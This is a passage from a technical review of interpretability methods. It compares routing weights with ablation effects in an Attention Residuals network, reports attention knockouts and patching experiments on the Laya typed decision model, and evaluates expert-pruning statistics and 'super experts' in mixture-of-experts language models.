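However, we can learn little from the lack of an effect of older blocks in the early layers. By Javadov's definition, a layer has older blocks only if it has at least four sources, and only one of the first nine layers does. The lack of an effect in the middle third is more informative because all nine of those layers have older blocks.

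### Whether the masses and the effects match

The masses are measured only at the final token of correctly answered prompts, while the cuts, as described, apply at every token of all 200 prompts. Removing the embedding could therefore cause the damage while the early MLPs process the names and values in the list, and the weights at those tokens may be quite different from those in the table.

The masses are also averages over all 28 layers, whereas nearly all the effect of removing the embedding arises in the first nine. The embedding's average of 0.228 gives a total weight of about 6.4. If all of this were in the first nine layers, the embedding would have an average weight of 0.71 there, more than twice as much as the current block could have. Mass and effect would then agree on which source matters most to the early MLPs. But the published averages are equally compatible with a much smaller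 embedding weight in those layers, so we cannot tell from them whether the most striking mismatch in the study is real. Reporting the masses for each third of the network would settle this.

Family size also affects the comparison, because the older blocks make up as many as five sources and each other family is a single source. If every source had equal weight at every step, the averages would be 0.335 for the older blocks, 0.245 each for the embedding and the current block, and 0.174 for the previous block. The older blocks' mass of 0.368 in attention is only slightly above 0.335, so a large total does not show that the network gives extra weight to the family's members.

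In the attention layers, the current block gets a weight of 0.338, compared with 0.245 under equal weights, and no other family exceeds its equal share by as much. Removing the current block also does the most damage in these layers, so weight and effect agree better there than the raw masses suggest. The mismatch in the MLPs remains after this adjustment, since the current block gets 0.603 and the embedding gets 0.228, slightly less than its equal share.

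The study therefore supports a weaker conclusion than a sharp dissociation, because average mass did separate the minor pathways from the major ones, and better-matched masses might also identify the most important ones.

### What the control can rule out

The control gives the clearest evidence that removing equal mass can have unequal effects. Its current block has a mass of 0.840 in both attention and MLP sublayers, but removing it lowers the log-probability by 2.64 in attention sublayers and 8.82 in MLP sublayers. The control's weights are known exactly at every layer and token, so the mismatched measurements cannot explain the difference. The effect evidently depends a great deal on which kind of sublayer receives the mixture.

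The network that produced this result never learned any routing, so a difference between attention and MLP sublayers is not enough to show learned routing, even in a network that did learn it. Javadov attributes the control's imbalance to some sublayers being more fragile than others when the inputs change. The same fragility could explain part of the imbalance in the trained network.

In the control, the average weight on the current block falls gradually, from 0.92 in the first third of the network to 0.76 in the last, but the damage from removing the block in the MLPs falls from 7.37 to 0.32. In attention, almost all the damage is in the first third. Removing the current block also does the most damage in the early layers of the trained network. This may be because early layers are fragile in general, since their outputs affect everything that follows, so the pattern is weak evidence that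 the network learned a special role for the current block.

The embedding and the older blocks have strong effects in the trained network and negligible ones in the control. Javadov's summary figure groups the current block with them, but that block has a larger effect in the control (8.24) than in the trained network (4.17).

The control is a limited test even for the other two families, because they have little weight in it. Removing the embedding from the control redistributes about 4% of the weight, compared with about 20% in the trained network. A 4% change might do little damage in almost any network. A closer control would be a network trained from the start with fixed weights, spread about as widely as those of the trained network. This seems feasible, since the fixed-weight version that Chen and colleagues trained had a lower loss than the standard model.

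The control also shows why adding or subtracting these drops is risky. Removing the current block from the MLPs alone caused a larger drop (8.82) than removing it from both kinds of sublayer (8.24). The second ablation included everything in the first, so the difference cannot represent a positive contribution from attention's use of the current block.

### What the family labels contain

In Chen and colleagues' design, the current block's source contains only what that block has produced so far, but in the code that Javadov used, it seems to contain the running total of everything since the embedding.

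Removing every source except the current block's at each mixing step in the control gave an accuracy of 0.555 and lowered the log-probability by only 0.015. The control is a standard transformer, which takes the whole running total as its input, so it could hardly have worked this well if the source had contained only the latest block's outputs. Luo and Cai also say that increasing the bonus on this source can return the network to standard residual behaviour, which would make sense only if the source holds the full total. According to Javadov, both networks use the same forward function, so the source probably holds the full total in the trained network too.

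If so, removing the embedding has a different meaning. The first four layers have just two sources: the embedding, now written e, and the running total e + d, where d is the sum of all outputs so far. If the embedding's routing weight is a, the mixture is

a e + (1 − a)(e + d) = e + (1 − a)d.

When the experimenter removes the embedding and renormalises, the mixture changes from e + (1 − a)d to e + d. In these layers, the cut therefore leaves the embedding's coefficient at one and increases the weight on d, the outputs added to it.

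The drop of 6.38 might then arise largely because early MLPs receive too much of the earlier outputs. Removing the current block instead leaves only e in the first four layers, and doing this in the MLPs of the first nine layers lowers the log-probability by only 1.12. Both results would make sense if the early MLPs relied mainly on the embedding and had learned to keep other inputs small. They would still depend on the routing weight, but this differs from Javadov's suggestion that the embedding's content enters at the early MLPs.

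The same overlap could explain why removing the previous block has so little effect. If the current block's source already includes the previous block's output, that output remains in the mixture after the removal. Javadov leaves open whether the previous block is unused.

This cut changed 18 answers in the trained network, which is also hard to reconcile with a source that has no causal role. The same cut changed only one answer in the control, though the previous block has less than half as much weight there. The results support the claim that removing the previous block's separate source had little effect on the average log-probability in this task.

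The apparent difference in what the sources hold also makes it harder to apply Javadov's findings to Kimi K3. The kind of source may affect whether routing helps, and a network that benefits from its routing could use it quite differently from one that does not. Luo and colleagues found that Attention Residuals with running totals as sources did worse than a standard transformer at about one billion parameters, with a perplexity of 31.8 against 29.7 (lower is better). In a later paper, *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) used the separate output of each sublayer, and the design beat a standard transformer at that size, with a loss of 2.759 against 2.894. However, they had also changed the training data, and on a second set of data the same design did worse than the standard transformer, so the kind of source may not be the reason for the better result.

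### Which claims survive

Javadov reports no confidence intervals and tested only one checkpoint per condition, but sampling error in the prompts is unlikely to explain the largest differences. Suppose the paired differences between two cuts had a standard deviation of 5, which is large compared with most of the average drops. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval would be about ±0.7. The gap between 6.38 and 1.25 would far exceed that, but the gap in attention between the current block (2.44) and older blocks (1.89) would fall within it. The claim that attention's largest mass does not have the largest effect is therefore uncertain even apart from the mismatch in tokens and layers.

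Testing more prompts would not show how much the pattern varies between training runs. A second network with the same design might learn to use older blocks in the middle layers, or to rely less on the embedding. Javadov presents the three patterns only as the solution this network reached. The study also did not test an unrelated task, so it is unclear whether the most damaging cuts affected retrieval specifically. Removing the embedding reduced accuracy to 0.235, below the 0.36 that a network could get just by recognising which values were in the prompt, so this cut may have disrupted the network's processing in general.

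Javadov's broadest claim is that structured routing emerges only when routing has been part of training. The control could not have contradicted this, because its formula rules out any learned structure. It is still useful for the narrower purpose of showing that a network can produce a neat table of routing weights that contains no information about what the network has learned. Showing that training from scratch is necessary would also require networks that acquired their routing later, which Javadov lists as future work.

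Luo and Cai added Attention Residuals to pretrained standard models and continued training. The weights concentrated on the most recent layer, and when the bonus for recent information was adjustable, training increased it. The loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved by about 0.02, whereas training a model of that size from scratch with the new design improved it by 0.058. Judging by the weights and losses, the pretrained models seem to have made little use of the added routing, but Luo and Cai did not test this by ablation.

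Luo and colleagues later fine-tuned a pretrained model to route over the differences between successive states, and its largest weights averaged 0.87. One of the sources was an empty slot, so this average does not necessarily show strong selection among earlier layers. If most of the weight was on the empty slot, the model had mainly learned to leave its original residual stream unchanged.

The best-supported result is that the trained network's answers on this task depend on the embedding's routing weight in early MLPs and on older blocks' weights in late attention. Both effects are large compared with most of the other drops in the table, and neither appears in the control, although the control's smaller weights make that comparison less decisive. It is still unclear whether cutting the embedding removes needed information or upsets the balance of the mixture. Replacing the embedding source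 with a different token's embedding at the same weight, in the same checkpoint, could distinguish these explanations.

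## Worked example: blocking attention between tokens in a decision model

Experimenters can also learn what a network takes from a source by using inputs in which two sources point to different answers. They cut each source in turn and see which answer the network gives. Khan and colleagues at Intel did this with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options without generating text.

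### Two sources for every option

Laya is a typed decision model, meaning it returns a probability for each option a user supplies with a question. Developers use these models for tasks like routing support tickets and moderating content. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a description, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) explain in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* that developers use the description to state the rule the model should apply. The name is only supposed to identify the option.

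In Laya's input, each option consists of a marker token, the name, a colon and the description. The question comes before the options, and the text the model judges comes after them. An encoder with 28 layers of 16 heads processes the whole input, and each token can attend to both earlier and later ones. Two more transformer layers and a small MLP then turn the vector at each marker into that option's score. A marker can receive information from its own option's name and description, the question, the text and the other options. An experimenter can block each source separately.

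### The conflict test

Ordinary accuracy cannot show whether the model uses names or descriptions, because they normally point to the same option. Khan and colleagues worked mainly with v1, a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned on 2,818 synthetic examples. It answered 86.4% of 951 test questions correctly. Deleting every description lowered its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and replacing the names with letters lowered it by 1.2. A model could therefore get about the same score using only names, only descriptions or both.

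Azizi and colleagues measured another Laya checkpoint's accuracy at 0.849 with both names and descriptions, 0.856 with names alone and 0.797 with descriptions alone. Accuracy fell to 0.136 when each description appeared under the name of a different class. The model could use the descriptions, but it mostly followed the names when it had both.

The conflict test of Khan and colleagues moves each name to the next option's description. Suppose the options are "billing", "technical" and "other", and a customer complains about being charged twice. After the move, "billing" comes before the description of technical problems, and "other" comes before the description of invoices and payments. The option with the invoice description is still correct. A model that follows descriptions will choose it, while a model that follows names will choose "billing".

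In this test, v1 followed the name on 58.8% of the questions and the description on 33.1%. The original Laya followed the name on 52.7% and the description on 29.8%. On the rest, the models chose an option with neither the right name nor the right description.

Moving the names could also disturb a model that ignores what they mean. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked for this on 1,200 two-option questions by measuring how often Laya chose a different description after the names were swapped. Swapping "yes" and "no" changed 76.9% of its decisions, compared with 6.5% for "0" and "1", so most of the effect comes from the meaning of the names.

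Even a model that ignored names would sometimes appear to follow them. If it chose the wrong description on 10% of three-option questions, and its errors were split evenly between the two wrong options, it would appear to follow the name on about 5% of questions.

### Blocking one source at a time

Khan and colleagues ran the knockouts on 320 questions, 80 of each of four types: which department should handle a message, its topic, the kind of hardware failure it describes and the sentiment it expresses. v1 followed names more often in this balanced sample (66.9%) than in the full set, because nearly half of the full set were department questions, on which it followed names least often.

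They blocked attention in every head of four consecutive layers, then moved the window by two layers and repeated. As in the original attention knockout, the remaining weights increased so that they still summed to one. They used the department and topic questions to choose which parts of the network to examine, and the failure and sentiment questions to test those choices. The table shows results for v1, with layers numbered from 0.

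| Marker's attention blocked to | Layers | Name followed: department, topic | Name followed: failure, sentiment | Accuracy with normal names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 58.8% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Its own name | 14–17 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Its own name | All | 5.6% | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Its own description | 14–17 | 81.9% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| The question | 14–17 | 58.1% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
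| The text | 14–17 | 58.8% | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| The text | All | 56.9% | 71.2% | 90.3% |
| Other options | 14–17 | 61.9% | 71.9% | 90.3% |

Across all four types, blocking the name in layers 14 to 17 lowered name-following from 66.9% to 16.2%. The model switched mainly to the correct description, so the block did not simply confuse it. On the failure and sentiment questions, the share of answers that followed the correct description rose from 23.1% to 77.5%. Blocking the description raised name-following across all four types to 86.2%.

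The other cuts served as controls, in case these layers are sensitive to any interference. Blocking the question, the text or the other options changed name-following by at most 5.9 points in any window.

The drop from 75.0% to 19.4% shows that the choice of layers generalizes to question types that weren't used to choose them. But v1 was trained on all four types, so this is little evidence about unfamiliar questions. Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model without the failure and sentiment questions. On the same 320 questions, the cut lowered its name-following from 64.4% to 17.5%.

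Accuracy stayed at 90.3% when the markers could not attend to the text in any of the encoder's layers. This shows only that the markers do not need direct access to the text in the encoder, since the model cannot classify a text without using it. The tokens of the names and descriptions can also attend to the text, so they may already hold the result of a comparison with it when the markers attend to them. The two layers after the encoder also still had access to the text.

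A name could also affect the decision indirectly, through its option's description. Khan and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between names and descriptions in all layers, one direction at a time. Name-following stayed high, at 71.9% and 71.6%, so it does not require this route.

### How much of the name gets through

The conflict test measures which source the model follows, and the model may stop following the name even if much of the name's information still gets through. The fall from 66.9% to 16.2% therefore doesn't show that the cut removes about three quarters of the information in the names. Khan and colleagues ran a more direct test by deleting all the descriptions, which left the names as the only guide to what each option meant.

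| Name blocked in layers | v1: accuracy with names only | v1: name followed in conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% |
| 14–17 | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| 12–19 | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| All | 12.7% | 7.3% |

These figures are for all 951 questions, on which random guessing would score about 25%. With layers 14 to 17 blocked, v1 still scored 61.5% from the names alone, so much of their information must reach the markers through other layers. Blocking these layers evidently weakens the name's influence enough for the description to outweigh it, but doesn't eliminate it.

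Blocking each marker's attention to its own option's name in every layer lowered accuracy to below chance, which missing information can't explain. This may be because each marker could still attend to the other options' names. A marker on a wrong option could then attend to a name that fitted the text, while the marker on the right option could not.

Rescaling also makes the conflict result harder to interpret. One head in layer 16 puts 71.8% of the markers' attention on the name, so removing that weight multiplies the remaining weights by about three and a half. If the head also attends to the description, the cut strengthens the description's influence while removing the name's. The names-only test has no descriptions to strengthen, so it shows that the cut does remove useful information about the names. But we cannot tell how much of the fall in name-following comes from the stronger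 descriptions without a version of the cut that leaves the other weights unchanged.

Azizi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the input. They altered one expression in Laya's code so that each option entered the network as its description alone. In the checkpoint that had scored 0.136 under conflict, accuracy rose to 0.807, while accuracy with matching names fell from 0.849 to 0.807. Removing the name from the input prevents it from affecting the output by any path, so this is a stronger test of whether the name matters, but it can't show where in the network the name has its effect.

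### Layers, and a check by patching

Blocking one layer at a time locates the effect more precisely than blocking four-layer windows. Blocking the name in layer 16 alone lowered name-following by 41.2 points, about four fifths of the drop from blocking layers 14 to 17. The only other layers with effects of at least five points were 13, 17 and 20.

Khan and colleagues describe layers 14 to 19 as the place where v1 reads the name. This range combines the two most effective windows, 14 to 17 and 16 to 19, which share layers 16 and 17. Cutting any one of the other four layers alone lowered name-following by less than five points, so it seems more accurate to say that v1 reads the name mainly in layer 16, with smaller contributions from nearby layers.

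To check the location by patching, they ran each question once with its normal names and once with the moved names, then copied vectors from the normal run into the moved-name run after a given layer. The restoration score is the share of the lost score margin that the copied vectors recover, where the margin is the correct option's score minus its best rival's.

| Vectors copied | Questions | After layer 12 | After layer 15 | After layer 16 | After layer 20 | After layer 24 |
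|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | Department, topic | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Markers | Failure, sentiment | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | Department, topic | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Names | Failure, sentiment | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Copying the markers' activations after layer 12 has almost no effect, because the markers still attend to the moved names in later layers. By layer 24, the markers already contain the effect of the moved names, so repairing the name tokens no longer helps. The largest change occurs between layers 15 and 16, which matches the single-layer knockouts. Patching doesn't block attention or rescale weights, so this agreement makes it less likely that the location found by the knockouts is a side effect of the knockout method.

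Copying the vectors of the question, text or description tokens restored almost nothing at any layer. For the text, this is weak evidence because both runs contained the same text, and patching can reveal only information that differs between runs.

### Comparing weight with effect

The routing weights are a poor guide to which sources decide the conflict. Averaged over all heads and all 28 layers, v1's markers gave 24.9% of their attention to the question and 17.3% to the text, but only 5.4% to their own name and 3.7% to their own description. Yet the name and description were the only ones with large effects. Most of the cuts covered only four layers, but this is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the question received even more attention in the middle layers (27.4%).

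Attention weight was a better guide to where the markers read the name. However, the rank correlation of 0.73 mentioned earlier is imprecise because the 13 windows overlap. Each covers four layers and shares two of them with the next window, and only seven non-overlapping windows would fit into 28 layers. The 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.9 with 13 independent points, and from just below zero to about 0.96 with seven.

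Layers 5 and 6 are clear exceptions. They are among the six layers where the name receives the most attention, but blocking that attention in any window within layers 0 to 7 changed name-following by at most 0.6 points. The markers can attend to the same names again in later layers, so blocking this attention early may not matter.

The near-zero correlation over 448 heads comes from ablating each head's entire output, not only its attention to names. The outcome was the difference in score between the option with the right name and the option with the right description.

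This gap averaged 7.5 points before ablation. Ablating head 3 in layer 16 lowered it by 3.81 points, and ablating head 4 in layer 15 lowered it by 3.70. In the layer 16 head, 71.8% of the markers' attention went to the name, compared with 0.0% in the layer 15 head. The layer 15 head may prepare information that later heads use, or affect how the model processes the text, so its effect doesn't show that attention to names is a poor way to identify the heads that take information from them.

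The correlation also takes the direction of each effect into account. Some heads lower the named option's score, so ablating them widens the gap. These opposing effects are largest in layers 16, 17 and 8. Such a head ranks near the bottom even if it attends strongly to the name. A correlation with the size of the effect, ignoring its direction, would be a fairer test of the weights.

The heads with the largest effects show some sign of a relationship between attention to the name and the effect of ablation. In 21 of the 448 heads, markers gave more than 30% of their attention to the name. Four of these 21 are among the 20 heads whose ablation narrowed the gap most, compared with about one expected by chance. But the head with the most attention to names, head 1 in layer 16, is not among those 20.

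Coding mistakes can also distort a ranking of heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. In a small GPT-2, the results correlated at only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. Khan and colleagues intervened inside the attention function, where the heads should still be separate. Huang's rankings of the heads on two halves of the data correlated at 0.97, so the order of heads can be stable.

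An ablation can also block only the relevant attention within chosen heads. Floro and Benedetto (2026) did this in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, using questions such as who should give a talk on feng shui. The models could choose either of two people with different cultural backgrounds, or say that either would do. In two or three heads per model, the researchers blocked only the attention from the relevant background to the cultural item. This weakened the background's influence on the choice by 9% to 23%. For four of the eight models, they also tested 100 random sets of heads per model, and none had as large an effect. They found the original heads by looking for attention that differed between matching and mismatched backgrounds, which may be a better way to choose heads than average attention weight.

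### No single head accounts for the effect

Ablating a single head in v1 reduced name-following by at most 8.8 points, or seven of the 80 questions used for this test. Ablating more heads reduced it further but also made the model less accurate. With the top 40 heads ablated, name-following on the failure and sentiment questions fell from 75.0% to 40.6%, and accuracy with normal names fell from 90.3% to 74.7%. With the top 80 ablated, accuracy fell to 41.9%. Blocking attention to names in four layers reduced name-following more than ablating either 40 or 80 heads and left accuracy almost unchanged, so this narrower intervention is much better evidence about the model's use of the name.

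Other conflicts seem to depend on fewer heads. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. Where the models had answered from memory, ablating fewer than 5% of the heads switched 68% to 96% of the answers to the colour in the picture. In v1, ablating the top 20 heads, also just under 5%, lowered name-following on the failure and sentiment questions only from 75.0% to 65.0%. The two studies chose their heads differently, which may explain part of the difference.

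### Models trained with moved names

Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Laya with extra copies of some training examples. In these copies, the names were either neutral (letters, numbers or random strings) or moved from other descriptions. This name-randomised model followed the name on 10.9% of the 951 conflict questions. Training with moved names alone brought the rate down to 6.8%, while training with neutral names alone left it at 51.6%.

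The knockouts show that this model still uses the names. On the 320-question sample, blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised its name-following from 11.2% to 55.9%, and blocking them in all layers raised it to 68.8%. Khan and colleagues conclude that the new training strengthened the competing influence of the descriptions without removing the influence of the names. Blocking only the names lowered name-following from 11.2% to 4.7%, which on its own could have suggested that names hardly mattered to this model.

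The training also appears to have changed how the model reads names. With no descriptions in the input, the name-randomised model scored 83.0%, about the same as v1. Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 then lowered its score to 24.8%, roughly chance, whereas v1 still scored 61.5%. A second pair of models showed the same pattern, with scores of 29.4% and 58.0% after blocking. The name-randomised models seem able to make little use of names outside these four layers.

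### Failed predictions and the range of the evidence

Before running the experiments, Khan and colleagues wrote down predictions based on the layout of the input and earlier research on similar encoders. Nine of the 12 they could score were wrong. They had expected the markers to read names in layers 0 to 7, and they had expected blocking the text to reduce accuracy more than blocking any part of the options. They had also predicted that ten heads would account for at least half of the total head effect, but the top ten accounted for 29%. No third party recorded the predictions in advance, but the high failure rate gives little reason to think they were adjusted to fit the results.

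The first of these errors shows why it helps to sweep the whole network. If the researchers had tested only the layers where they expected an effect, they would have found almost none and could have concluded that the markers do not use names.

One language model wrote and labelled all the test questions, and a different model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the set. The inputs averaged 101 tokens. In the topic questions, each description repeats the option's name, which makes it easier for the model to do without the name. Longer texts, or descriptions that state complicated rules, could lead to different results.

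The knockouts cover five checkpoints, all versions of Laya. In the original version, blocking names in layers 14 to 17 lowered name-following only from 54.1% to 28.1%, while blocking them in all layers lowered it to 10.9%. Even versions of the same model therefore differ in how much they depend on those layers. VON, another typed decision model that Azizi and colleagues tested, normally receives only the descriptions, so it has no attention to names to block. When they added the names to its input, its accuracy under conflict fell from 0.851 to 0.228.

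## Worked example: expert gates in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the sources are the experts, and the router gives most of them zero weight at each token. Engineers use records of which experts the router selects to decide which ones to remove permanently, so it matters in practice whether a low weight means a small contribution.

### From router scores to gate values

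The router has one learned vector for each expert. It scores an expert by taking the dot product of this vector and the token's normalised vector (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*). The k experts with the highest scores process the token, and a softmax turns the scores into gate values. Every other expert has a gate value of zero, so ablating it at that token changes nothing.

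Models differ in how they scale the gate values. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2, the gate values of the selected experts sum to less than one, as in the formula described at the start. Qwen3 and IBM's Granite rescale them to sum to one. An experimenter needs to know which rule a model follows, as Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) show in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*. They disabled half the experts in every MoE layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When the remaining experts kept their gate values, perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) rose from 9.0 to 17.2. When those values were rescaled to sum to one, perplexity rose to 258,622, because rescaling made the experts' combined output much larger, relative to the residual stream, than it was in training. In Granite-3.1-3B, which normally rescales, perplexity was lower with rescaling (74) than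 without it (113).

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token without being selected by the router. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed experts. The shared experts still run when an experimenter removes a routed expert, so the ablation measures only what that routed expert adds to them.

### Why pruning methods rank experts

An MoE model must keep all its experts in memory even though each token uses only a few. *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Mixtral-8x7B takes up about 180 GB at full precision, and that each token uses about 28 GB of it. Pruning experts saves some of that memory. The usual method runs sample text through the model, collects statistics on each expert, and deletes the lowest-ranked ones in each layer.

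Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) propose one such statistic in *REAP the Experts*. For each expert, REAP multiplies the gate value by the length of the expert's output, g(x)‖E(x)‖, and averages the product over the tokens routed to that expert. Kobayashi and colleagues used the same weighted length for attention. The table compares REAP with four simpler statistics.

| Statistic | Why it might show importance | What it leaves out |
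|---|---|---|
| Usage (share of tokens that select the expert) | Training should teach the router to select useful experts | How much the expert adds when selected |
| Activation norm (size of the expert's outputs) | Large outputs can move the residual stream further | The gate value |
| Average gate value when selected | A high value gives the expert more of the mixture | The size of the output |
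| Spread of the outputs | Varied outputs may carry more information about the input | The gate value |
| REAP | It measures the size of what the expert adds | Direction, and what later layers do with it |

All of these rate each expert on its own. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) points out that they therefore ignore interactions between experts, such as when two experts can each replace the other.

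### Removing the highest- and lowest-ranked experts

Engmann and colleagues tested the first four statistics on OLMoE (which selects 8 of 64 routed experts per token), Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (4 of 60) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64). They examined five layers in each model, from the first MoE layer to the last.

For each statistic and layer, they took 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. At each position, they ranked the active experts by the statistic, replaced the highest-ranked expert's output with zeros, and recorded how much the loss changed at that position. They did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic identifies the experts that matter, removing the highest-ranked expert should tend to increase the loss more.

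There were 60 tests, 20 per model. To pass, a statistic needed a p-value below 0.0025 in a paired t-test, a threshold that corrects for the number of tests per model, and a consistent result in the Wilcoxon test. None passed, and the largest standardised difference (d) was 0.222.

A control ranking used each expert's gate value at the token itself instead of its average over the text. It predicted the effect of removal in only one of the 15 layers, OLMoE's last, where d was 0.231. A pruning method could not use this ranking, because the method has to choose the experts before the model sees the tokens.

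### How much the 60 tests rule out

The largest of the 60 effects is almost the same size as the control effect that Engmann and colleagues accepted.

| | Spread of outputs, last layer of Qwen | Gate value at the token, last layer of OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.222 | 0.231 |
| 95% interval | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| p-value, t-test | 0.002 | 0.0013 |
| p-value, Wilcoxon test | 0.036 | 0.019 |
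| Corrected threshold | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Their verdict | Noise | Real effect |

The paper dismisses the Qwen result because of its Wilcoxon p-value, but the Qwen and OLMoE results both pass the Wilcoxon test at p < 0.05 and both fail it at the corrected threshold.

They also argue that the control rules out a lack of statistical power. However, detecting one effect of 0.231 doesn't show that the tests could detect smaller ones. With 200 positions and a significance threshold of 0.0025, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27, which is larger than any in the study.

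The 15 published effects for each statistic are more informative together than one at a time.

| Ranking | Positive effects out of 15 | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 10 | 0.03 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.06 |
| Average gate value when selected | 8 | 0.01 |
| Spread of the outputs | 12 | 0.06 |
| Gate value at the token (control) | 13 | 0.08 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent across layers, but the activation norm had a positive effect in all but one of the 15 tests. If the tests were independent, the 95% interval for the average effect would be about 0.03 to 0.10. The tendency is weak, but not much weaker than the control's. Pruning adds up effects over many tokens, so a weak tendency at each token could still be useful. The study's negative conclusion seems best supported for the average gate value, the statistic closest to routing mass.

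They did not include REAP among the four statistics, but a separate analysis comes close to testing it. Because they replace an expert's output with zeros, the resulting shift in the residual stream has a length of exactly g(x)‖E(x)‖, and the average of this length for an expert is its REAP score. Across the 60 routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, the rank correlation between this shift and a measure of importance to the model's output scores was 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the other four. The correlation between gate value and shift was higher, from 0.56 to 0.74. Gate values therefore predicted the size of the shift better than the shift predicted the effect on the output.

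### Removing most of the active experts

Although these statistics are weak evidence about single experts, pruning still works. Engmann and colleagues argue that this is because so many experts are dispensable that almost any choice of which to prune will do. To test this, they removed between one and seven of the eight active experts in six layers of OLMoE, starting with the one with the highest gate value, at 500 token positions per test.

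In the tested layers up to layer 9 (layers 0, 1, 7, 8 and 9), removing seven of the eight experts raised the average loss by no more than 0.083, which corresponds to a fall of about 8% in the typical probability of the actual next token. In the last layer, layer 15, it raised the average loss by 0.431, a fall of about 35%. The median rise in that layer was below 0.02, but the loss rose by more than 2.6 at the worst-affected 5% of positions.

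Each of these cuts affected one layer, whereas pruning removes experts from many layers at every token. Cheng and colleagues deleted half of the experts in every layer of the instruction-tuned OLMoE and let the router choose among the rest. Perplexity rose from 10.9 to between 86 and 106 for three random selections, an increase in loss of more than 2. Clearly, experts that seem dispensable in single-layer tests cannot all be removed together without greatly increasing the loss.

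Deleting the experts with the lowest activation norms was worse still, with a perplexity of 233. This supports the claim that the statistic is no better than random choice in OLMoE. In Granite-3.1-3B, however, selecting experts by activation norm gave a perplexity of 44, while random selections gave between 284 and 1,312. Granite uses a fifth of its experts for each token, compared with an eighth or less in the three audited models, so it may have less redundancy.

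### Pruning studies that report success

But sparser selection doesn't always make the criteria interchangeable. Lasby and colleagues pruned half of the experts in several models, then measured how well the pruned models wrote code on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Experts selected per token | Intact | Pruned by usage | Pruned by activation norm | Pruned by REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 8 of 128 | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
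| GLM-4.5-Air | 8 of 128 | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 8 of 160 | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 8 of 384 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

These models select an even smaller share of their experts than the three models Engmann and colleagues tested. Yet in the two largest, pruning by usage destroyed the ability to write code, while REAP preserved nearly all of it. At least some statistics therefore help identify which experts a model can do without.

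The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Engmann and colleagues compare only experts that are active at the same token, remove one, and measure the loss at that position. A pruning method also compares experts that are rarely active together, and the pruned model is evaluated on whole tasks. As Engmann and colleagues acknowledge, a statistic that predicts poorly at single tokens may still work for pruning.

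The success of pruning also depends on the sample text. When Lasby and colleagues collected the statistics from general web text instead of code, code-writing accuracy collapsed, and several of the pruned models scored zero. REAP and the other statistics measure an expert's importance for the kind of input sampled, so an expert that is safe to delete for one task may be essential for another.

Pruning in stages shows that interactions between experts matter too. Jaiswal and colleagues compared 16 statistics on Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of its eight experts in each layer, and the activation norm performed best overall. When they removed half of the experts at once, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 14.7 using the activation norm and to 17.1 using random choice. When they removed an eighth at a time and recalculated the statistic after each round, perplexity rose to 10.4 using the activation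 norm and to 15.9 using random choice. Most of the advantage over random choice came from recalculating, presumably because an expert's importance changes as others are removed.

The earlier warning about single random sets also applies to pruning, as Cheng and colleagues note in *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026). When they deleted a random quarter of Granite-3.1-3B's experts, three different selections gave perplexities of 21, 25 and 746.

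### Super experts

Removing a random selection of experts can badly damage the model if the selection includes one that the whole model depends on. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li et al., 2025) describes such "super experts". Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and removing three super experts raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.7 to 59.9. When the model reasoned step by step, its score on a set of maths problems fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached the output length limit. Removing three random experts from the same layers left the maths score at 88.0%.

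Su and colleagues call these super experts and identify them by their extreme outputs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three experts' largest output values range from 430 to 744, and the next expert's is 64. The router sends the first token of a text to them especially strongly. Their output then gives that token a few extremely large values in the residual stream, which turn it into an attention sink. When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90%.

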